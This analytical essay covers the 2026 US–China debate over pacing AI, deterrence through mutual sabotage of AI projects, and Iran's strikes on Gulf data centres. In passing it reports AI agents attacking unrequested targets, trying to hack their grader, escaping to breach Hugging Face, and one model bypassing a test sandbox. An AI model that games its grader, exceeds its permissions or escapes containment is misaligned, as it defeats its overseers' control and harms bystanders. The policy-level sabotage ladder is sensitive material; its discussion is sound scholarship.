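In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies called for slower progress. The most detailed proposal came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

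Amodei proposed in an essay that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also asked Washington to restrict China's access to AI technology. These restrictions included a ban on selling China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei wrote that if the United States carried out such measures well, they would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Chinese journalists picked out in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

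Beijing responded quickly. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised the stoking of fear and confrontation. The ministry also objected to the call for continued chip restrictions, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

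The Chinese experts quoted by People's Daily Online suspected two motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said companies raise their valuations by portraying AI as powerful and dangerous. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it.

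Some Americans were also wary of Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has also openly favoured an American lead. In an essay on the competition with China in 2028, it argued that a large lead would be "enormously advantageous" and would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

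The request for chip controls is weak evidence of manipulation, however, because someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead would ask for them, as would someone who wanted to weaken China. The request does make the alarm harder for Beijing to act on, since even a Chinese official who was convinced of the danger would see that the proposed remedy would leave China further behind.

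Amodei was also speaking for a company, and the American government disagreed with the call to slow down. A few days before the essay appeared, Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Donald Trump said on 14 September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, and that "whoever wins AI wins", as The Straits Times reported. Even if Beijing had accepted the alarm and offered to slow down, it would have had no reason to expect the United States to do the same.

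### China's own alarm

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Сизов (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, reported no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen named six risks, which the Chinese financial website 金融界 set out in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

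| Risk | What Chen described |
|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Cyberattacks | American models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gathering data with AI, and Chinese users giving sensitive information to foreign AI products |
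| Technological monopoly | Leading countries using "national security" to justify export restrictions and closed systems |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data, and laws that lag behind the technology |
| Warfare | Algorithms that help armies gather intelligence, choose targets and strike |

Chen's warning carries more official weight than Amodei's essay because Chen is a minister and Amodei is a chief executive. Four of the six risks Chen lists involve other states or "hostile forces", and the fourth on the list is largely a complaint about the kind of restrictions Amodei wanted. The list does not include an AI system escaping human control.

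Chen also had his own interest in warning about AI, because the measures he proposed could give security agencies such as his ministry more influence. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his essay called for a platform to monitor AI risks and provide early warnings, stricter security reviews, new laws, and more research on chips and software. But Chen did not ask American companies to slow down, so the essay is hard to read as an attempt to stop them.

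American readers noticed a gap between what China feared and what it was doing. Rao (2026) presented the two together in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Introducing an English translation of the essay in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) observed that China still planned to advance "on all AI fronts" and spread the technology through its economy and government. These readings come from a journalist and a translator, and an American official with access to secret intelligence might see the essay differently.

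Both Chen and Amodei warned about AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. Agreement between rivals is usually better evidence than a warning from one side, particularly here, because Chen had to acknowledge the strength of American models. But if Chen learned about those models mainly from the companies' announcements, the two warnings are not independent.

Chen's list omits runaway AI, but Beijing has raised the concern elsewhere. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a government-backed safety framework from September 2024, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. An expanded version in 2025 added a principle of preventing loss of control. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Even the Global Times editorial argued that excluding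 China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control.

Beijing shared much of the worry behind Amodei's alarm but rejected the remedy. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China fears others may use "security" to restrict its technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. But he also thought the two powers were moving toward a more shared understanding of the risks.

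Later that month, Xi and Trump agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House announced the agreement, and Beijing did not immediately comment (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Unlike chip controls or a slowdown, a channel doesn't set either country back in the AI race, so a government can accept it without first deciding whether the other side's alarm is honest.

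### Making an alarm checkable

In the earlier example, a warning from a sender with 50% trust raised the receiver's belief in the danger to only 30%. Suppose the receiver then ran its own test, which was as accurate as the honest sender and whose mistakes were unrelated to the sender's. An alarming result would raise its belief to about 80%, and a reassuring one would cut it to about 5%. The receiver would learn far more from this test than from another warning.

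China and the United States could agree on a test and each run it on its own models. Chinese laboratories could then check part of Amodei's alarm by testing whether groups of their own agents attack targets unrelated to their task. They couldn't confirm that agents will be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, because that is a forecast. If both sides agreed on the number of tests beforehand and reported every result, neither could present only the most frightening ones.

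Both countries' models have already provided some evidence. The Straits Times reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Beijing might distrust a finding from Britain, a close American ally, but a Chinese laboratory could try to reproduce it.

Real incidents can provide evidence that the state giving the warning doesn't control. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A Chinese official would have more reason to trust the victim's records than a developer's account of its own tests, though publishing those records in full might help other attackers. The two governments could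 share such information through the new channel, but they would need to agree in advance on which incidents to report, because otherwise each could report only those that suited it.

Outside evaluators could examine evidence too sensitive to publish. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he promised a team of evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that they had begun work by November. China has not proposed anything similar, but The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent audits of open models.

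Evaluators chosen by an American company may satisfy American regulators without persuading the Chinese government, which can't be sure what they saw or what they agreed to leave out. Two national teams could instead apply the same method and compare results, or invite specialists from a country that both governments trust. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. This work would have to begin before an alarm, because a government that proposed a new inspection system during one might appear to be stalling.

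A sender can also make its alarm more believable by following its own advice. Suppose a manipulative sender had to slow its own AI programme whenever it warned, and so warned only 20% of the time. If honest senders still warned as often as before, a warning from a sender with 50% trust would raise belief in the danger to 48% instead of 30%.

Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue, and sometimes much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the company only sometimes does the right thing when it is against its own interests. Admitting evaluators is a real concession, but a much smaller one than falling behind. In the September essay, Amodei said that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That assurance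 may have made the proposal easier to accept in Washington, but it gave Beijing little evidence that the side proposing it would accept a disadvantage to follow its own advice.

The stricter reviews and new laws that Chen proposes would burden Chinese companies somewhat. But a ministry that wanted more control over those companies might welcome them even if it thought the danger was small, so an American official could learn little from the proposals about whether the alarm was sincere.

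## Whether a state that is behind can deter the leader from seeking AI dominance

A government that can't persuade a rival to slow down could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could stop any country from seeking AI dominance. They call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back for fear of retaliation. Under MAIM, rivals would disable a dangerous project before anyone finished it, rather than retaliate afterward.

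The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals would see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival.
2. They could detect the bid in time.
3. They could sabotage it at a tolerable cost.
4. The leader knows this and holds back.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, staff devices and buildings |
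| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. It also claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that governments should make MAIM more stable by agreeing on the steps of the escalation ladder, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities.

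A rival would take most of the steps on the escalation ladder of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) while the leader's project was already under way. MAIM therefore depends partly on compellence, which means making a state stop something it is already doing and is harder than deterring it from starting.

### What the leader stands to lose

Suppose a trailing state would lose 100 if its rival dominated it, and 30 by attacking the rival's project. If an attack were certain to work, the state would attack once it thought domination more than 30% likely. If it had a 40% chance of detecting the project and a 50% chance of attacking once it did, the leader would face a 20% chance of attack.

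A 20% chance of sabotage may not be enough to deter the leader. If dominance is worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 20, going ahead is worth 60 on average (80% of 100, minus 20). If sabotage did no harm beyond making the project fail, the leader would hold back only if it thought sabotage was more than 80% likely. For a 20% chance to deter it, the attack would have to do more than 300 in other damage.

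*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) similarly objects that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can be useful even if the leader keeps going. A rival could reserve its most severe threats for the most dangerous methods. In the example, the leader wouldn't give up a project worth 60 if it got nothing instead, but it would switch to a slower method worth 65 that nobody threatened to sabotage. The leader might also have to spend heavily on protection. If this spending raised the project's cost from 20 to 50, a 50% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the leader.

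### Whether superintelligence would bring domination

The loss of 100 is based on the assumption that superintelligence would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a lesser possibility, in which AI-designed cyberweapons or drones let a country overpower others without neutralising their nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed rival would then lose less. If it expected to lose 40, it would attack only if it thought this outcome more than 75% likely.

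Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others, because AI may improve without a sudden jump and China could probably steal the best American models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that domination may require a large lead. For example, a country whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one that was only slightly behind.

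Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human researchers. If such a recursion produced a decade of progress in a year, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

Such rapid progress would also make it easier to lose control of the AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. That risk reduces what the leader can expect to gain, but it doesn't reassure the trailing state, because a runaway system would endanger it too. The risk therefore strengthens the case for MAIM, even if it makes domination by the leader less likely.

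The trailing state's decision depends on what its officials believe, and the public evidence about China is mixed. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026) reported an academic's warning that China risked a decline in power that could even affect its leverage over Taiwan. A frightened state can try to catch up instead of attacking, and the academic wanted China to do so by overhauling its innovation system. In January, Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw little chance of catching up, but one analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy better chips.

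A trailing state would also be less tempted to attack if it feared defeat less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose greater resilience to deter conflict over AI. If resilience cut the trailing state's loss from 100 to 50, that state would attack only if it thought domination was more than 60% likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

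### Detecting a bid and deciding when to act

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes the 40% chance of detection. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Research may also be spread across many laboratories, and progress could be too fast for a rival to respond.

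A rival might also attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that China was close to superintelligence.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that all 10 would succeed if nobody interfered. A state that detects 40% of these bids and wrongly suspects 10% of the other projects will suspect 13 projects, of which four are real bids. Real bids would then make up 31% of the suspected projects, just above the 30% threshold, so the state would attack all 13, including nine harmless ones.

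Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to gather more evidence. If the state could check each project three times, with errors in one check unrelated to errors in the others, and attacked only after at least two alarming results, it would catch 35% of the real bids. About 58% of the projects it attacked would be real bids, compared with 31% before. But if a recursion took only days or weeks, as their critic David Abecassis fears, the state might not have time for a second check.

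Being behind in AI doesn't necessarily make a state worse at spying. Arnold thinks China may find spying easier than the United States does, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. China's habit of publishing its models helps the United States somewhat. If American companies improved their security to prevent theft, they would also make it harder for China to tell an ordinary project from a dangerous one.

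A state that detects a project still has to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. The leader could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. This makes the 50% chance of action doubtful, even if detection is perfect.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at a recursion, in which AI does AI research itself rather than merely assisting with it. But a laboratory could hand over a little more of the work to AI each month, so a rival that wanted to enforce this line would have to say how much human involvement was enough. In September 2026, Amodei already described AI as increasingly building the next generation of AI.

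Proponents of MAIM also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to test that limit. Wildeford and Delaney use a similar American statement, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, as evidence against MAIM. If the threat of nuclear retaliation deters destructive cyberattacks, it may also deter China from sabotaging American AI.

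### Sabotage without a war

The 30% threshold applies only if an attack is certain to stop the project. If an attack has a 60% chance of success, the trailing state should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 50% likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protecting a project would be very difficult. Large data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, might bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would be hard to expand. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

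Wildeford and Delaney argue that the leader could respond to sabotage by rebuilding, moving training elsewhere or spreading it across many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage wouldn't stop improvements in algorithms and chips, which would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They think deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja also aim only to hold off a dangerous race for some years while countries build a system that they can verify.

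The attacker's cost of 30 may also leave out the risk of war. If an attack had a 5% chance of starting a war that cost the attacker 1,000, the expected cost would rise from 30 to 80. The attacker would then need to think domination more than 80% likely for an attack to be worthwhile, even if the attack were certain to work.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit this risk by relying on cyberattacks. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that large AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. This would be a particular problem for China. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States apparently couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a nuclear warhead, so American leaders might have to decide how to respond to a strike on a data centre before they knew it wasn't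 a nuclear attack.

Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the attacker but less useful as a warning. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody identifies the attacker, since the leader would still fear losing its project. But they also want early attacks to signal to the leader that it has crossed a line, which an attack that looks like a technical fault can't do.

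Even a sound threat deters only if the leader understands it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the main governments would all have to believe that crossing certain limits would probably lead to sabotage or escalation.

Delaney gives rough odds for the whole argument, with China as the trailing state:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence
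- a 60% chance that, if so, Chinese attacks would set American AI back by six months or more
- a 60% chance that Washington would then give way.

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to give way. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show that making China more willing to attack would raise the risk of a wider conflict as well as the chance of restraint.

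### How a wider gap changes the threat

As the gap grows, the trailing state has more reason to attack but may be less able to, because the leader could use its better AI to find intruders and fix software flaws. The table shows one project at three stages, using invented numbers and assuming an attack still costs 30.

| Stage | Chance of domination if nobody attacks | Chance that an attack works | Expected loss avoided | Worth attacking? |
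|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 90% | 18 | No |
| Middle | 50% | 70% | 35 | Yes |
| Late | 90% | 30% | 27 | No |

A trailing state is most able to stop the leader's AI project early, when the danger is least clear. By the time the danger is obvious, an attack probably won't work. The trailing state's threat to attack is credible only between these two stages, and a leader that moved through that period quickly or secretly might never face a credible threat.

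A lower-cost attack could be worthwhile at every stage, but the state might still wait to see whether the project becomes dangerous. Suppose a cyberattack costs 10 and an early one would bring a net benefit of 8. If the project has a 40% chance of reaching the middle stage, where an attack would bring a net benefit of 25, and a 60% chance of coming to nothing, waiting has an expected net benefit of 10 (40% of 25). That is more than 8, so the state waits.

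Suppose the leader begins to strengthen its defences, so that an attack in the middle stage would work only 50% of the time. Waiting is then worth 6, and the state that is behind does better to attack at once. This supports the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that protecting AI projects could be destabilising. They compare such protection to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 to preserve nuclear deterrence.

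The historical precedents for MAIM mostly involve strong states and weaker targets. In the early 1960s the United States considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention more recent American efforts to stop that programme. These cases show that governments seriously consider preventive attacks, but they are little help in predicting whether a weaker state would attack a stronger one that could punish it severely.

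A state that is very far behind may be more willing to risk war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. China can still hope to catch up, so it has more to gain from waiting. Better American models don't make Russia's nuclear weapons less destructive, although AI might eventually help the United States find or intercept them. Iran didn't need advanced AI to threaten data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

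### Middle powers acting together

Another idea is for middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and Germany, to act together to deter both superpowers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have good reason to fear a recursion, because they would suffer too if it got out of control.

These countries would be unlikely to bomb an American data centre, but they could threaten to cut off trade. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A coalition that included the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could stop deliveries without attacking anyone. It could also resume deliveries if the superpower complied, which would make its assurance easier to believe. But an embargo does little to stop a project that already has its chips,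 so the coalition would have to act early, while the evidence was still weak.

The threat of an embargo would be more credible if several countries shared the losses from carrying it out. Suppose an embargo would certainly prevent a superpower from achieving dominance, its members would lose 30 in total, and five countries would each lose 20 if the superpower succeeded. No country would bear a loss of 30 alone to avoid losing 20, but each would accept an equal share of 6. But each would be better off still if the other four bore the whole loss, and the superpower could offer any of them a private deal to stay out.

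The coalition's voting rule would also matter. If each of the five governments independently had an 80% chance of supporting an embargo, all five would agree 33% of the time, and at least three would agree 94% of the time. A coalition that needed unanimity would therefore be much easier to defy, although an embargo by only three members might leave the superpower with other suppliers.

The United States might be more willing to stop if a coalition of middle powers threatened both superpowers than if the threat came from China, because it would know that China faced the same penalty for continuing. But American-led restrictions already deny China much advanced technology, so the coalition would have less left to withhold from Beijing. Many middle powers also depend on American military protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw in return.

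### Victor Gao's warning

In September 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, told the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", which sounds like MAIM. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes the remark and credits the South China Morning Post for its account of the speech. Gao also accused the United States of "weaponising and militarising AI".

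Gao's remark is incomplete as a deterrent threat. It names an outcome, dominance, that people may recognise only when it is too late to prevent, and the account mentions no threat of sabotage. Gao did describe two ways China could resist, saying that open-source AI could challenge American-led dominance and suggesting that China's control over rare earths could limit Washington's ability to turn AI into military power. Publishing models is a form of competition, and while withholding rare earths would be harmful, Gao apparently didn't say what would lead China to do it.

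Gao also speaks for a think tank and can't commit the Chinese government to anything. Beijing would face few consequences at home or abroad for ignoring the remark. A government can still use an unofficial speaker to test a rival's reaction, but American officials would need other evidence that Gao was doing this.

Chinese officials have also opposed dominance in milder terms. In June a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) reported in July that Xi Jinping said no single nation should dominate AI. Xi was describing how the world should be and, unlike Gao, did not say what China would prevent.

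A few weeks after Gao spoke, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, called AI a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation" and urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around it. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) also quotes Xie's call for both countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". An ambassador's words are better evidence of official policy than Gao's, but a government preparing to sabotage American AI would also have reason to sound friendly in public.

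In 1950, Chinese premier Zhou Enlai named both the American action China opposed and China's likely response, but Washington discounted his warning. Delaney expects a similar problem with AI because Beijing has given "final warnings" before without following through. To deter the United States from pursuing recursive AI self-improvement, China could tell Washington privately which kinds of research it would not tolerate and how it would respond. Outsiders might not hear of such a message, so the lack of a clear public threat doesn't prove that China hasn't made one privately.

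## Iran's 2026 threats against data centres in the Gulf

In 2026 Iran publicly threatened American-linked data centres and attacked several of them. Iran is far behind the United States in AI and much weaker militarily, so the episode is a rare real-world test of how a leading state responds to a weaker one's warning about AI infrastructure. But the two countries were already at war, which makes it hard to separate the effect of Iran's threats from that of its attacks.

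### From the first strikes to the Stargate video

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. The next morning, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attack badly impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps had trouble for more than a day. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility, saying the sites supported American military and intelligence networks.

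On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran that held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army. The same day, an IRGC-affiliated outlet published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran planned to attack in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*.

The IRGC then named 18 companies on 31 March. It threatened to target one of their facilities for every assassination in Iran after the following evening, as bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reported. Most were American, but the list included G42, the Emirati company that leads the UAE's largest AI project.

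On 2 April the IRGC said it had carried out this threat by striking Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain. Dubai's government first called the Oracle report fake news. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), it later confirmed that debris from an intercepted weapon had hit the front of Oracle's building. Iran therefore seems to have exaggerated a near miss. The Bahrain claim has better support, because the Financial Times reported a drone strike on an Amazon data centre there on 1 April.

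The best-known threat came in a video the next day. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, Iran would retaliate against energy and technology facilities in Israel and against similar companies in the region with American shareholders. He said these targets would face "complete and utter annihilation". The video then zoomed in on Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. Some accounts date the video to 5 April, but Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) reproduces posts of it from 3 April.

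### What Iran and the United States did next

The two countries agreed to a Pakistani-mediated ceasefire on 8 April, and President Trump signed an initial deal in June. Fighting resumed on 8 July. Two days later, Trump said that talks would continue but that the ceasefire was over (CNA, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*, 2026).

Iran first acknowledged "attacks on power infrastructure" on 17 July. Its energy ministry didn't say whether American bombs had hit power plants, transmission lines or something else, according to *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (Associated Press, 2026). Iran had meanwhile struck a power and water plant in Kuwait, in what *US Bombs Iranian Infrastructure; Tehran Hits Kuwait Power Plant In Retaliation* (Pandey, 2026) describes as retaliation.

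On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC couldn't verify this, but *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) later cited satellite images of extensive damage. According to Goldman, the two sides had attacked at least five data centres by early August, including one in Iran that the United States hit.

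| Date of threat | Condition | Threatened target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Further assassinations in Iran | Facilities of 18 named companies | A reported strike on Amazon in Bahrain, and debris on Oracle's building in Dubai |
| 3 April | American attacks on Iran's power plants | Energy and technology sites, with Stargate UAE shown on screen | A ceasefire five days later |
| 16 July | American attacks on Iran's power plants | Infrastructure across the region | Strikes on a Kuwaiti power and water plant and on Amazon in Bahrain |

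In late August, Xinhua's *U.S., Iran reach ceasefire agreement* (2026) relayed a Russian report, based on unnamed sources, of a new ceasefire. The wider conflict had not ended by early December. None of the reported attacks on data centres was on Stargate UAE.

### A clear condition and a weak assurance

The April video was a deterrent threat, which is the easier kind to make. In it, Iran warned the United States against bombing power plants, which Trump had only threatened to do. Such an attack is much easier to recognise than a bid for AI dominance.

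The assurance was much weaker. Iran had attacked Amazon's data centres on 1 March without linking them to power plants. It tied its threat to assassinations on 31 March and to power plants on 3 April, though the video also declared every information technology company in the region a legitimate target. An American official could reasonably have concluded that sparing the power plants wouldn't keep the data centres safe. Even after the ceasefire, a drone started a fire at the UAE's Barakah nuclear power plant in May, and PBS (2026) reported that the government was still investigating who had launched it.

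Suppose there was a 40% chance of losing the whole $30 billion project if the United States bombed the power plants and a 10% chance if it didn't. Bombing would then add $9 billion to the expected losses. If the earlier attacks had convinced Washington that Iran might well strike Stargate anyway, raising the 10% to 30%, bombing would add only $3 billion. The attacks that made Iran's threat believable therefore also reduced the benefit of complying with it.

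### What Iran had proved

The satellite images showed that Iran knew where Stargate was, even though the location wasn't public. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. But the images didn't show that a missile could get through to the site.

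The strikes on Amazon were better evidence of Iran's capability, although observers disagreed about how much they proved. Tom's Hardware asked why Iran hadn't already hit Stargate if it could, and whether the earlier hits were lucky. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the strikes made the threat "not mere rhetoric". CSIS described the damage as moderate in March, but it proved lasting. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by MSN, reported in mid-September that damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Iran had shown that it could disable a data centre for half a year, which is far less than annihilating a campus beside a military base but would still be very expensive.

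Iran could prove its capability with a drone attack and still threaten more attacks, because Gulf governments that had seen one would still have to stop the next. A state that proves its capability by revealing a software flaw can lose the use of that flaw, because its target can then fix it.

Iran's weakness in AI seems to have made little difference to how others judged the threat. Small Wars Journal and CSIS both based their assessments on what Iranian drones had already done. Reuters' sources said the UAE was planning interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and buildings underground or inside mountains, all of which protect against drones and missiles. The UAE may be strengthening its cyber defences too, but these plans suggest that Iran's power to hurt was what worried officials.

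There is also little sign that Iran's weakness made its warnings seem defensive. In the CSIS analysis, Emily Harding urged Washington to declare that it would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and to meet the first test of this policy with "decisive force". This is one analyst's recommendation, made after Iran had attacked, and people might have read the same warnings more generously if Iran had been at peace.

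### A target in someone else's country

Iran addressed its threat to the United States, but the attack would have hit the UAE. The Emirati government couldn't meet Iran's condition itself, because it didn't control whether American aircraft bombed Iranian power plants. It could only lobby Washington, protect the site or try to reach its own understanding with Tehran.

In the earlier example, bombing the power plants added $9 billion to the expected losses. If American companies bore a third of this, their share would be $3 billion. A government that valued the bombing at $5 billion would go ahead if it counted only American losses, and hold back if it counted its ally's losses as its own. Whether a threat against an asset in a third country deters the stronger state therefore depends on how much that state cares about the host country. The threat can also strain the alliance, since the host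 may want restraint when its protector doesn't.

Before the war, the UAE had aligned itself closely with the United States, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American chips. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* argues that this alignment, together with the data centres' military uses, helped make them targets. Rather than loosen its ties with the United States, an Emirati official might want the UAE to ask for more American protection in return for the risk.

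Iran also seems to have been addressing the companies. The video included photographs of technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to TechSpot (2026). Companies can't stop the bombing, but they can postpone investments or move their customers' data, and Amazon advised its clients in the region to move theirs. After the IRGC named the 18 companies, Intel said it was taking steps to protect its workers and facilities, while Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan did not give Quartz a statement.

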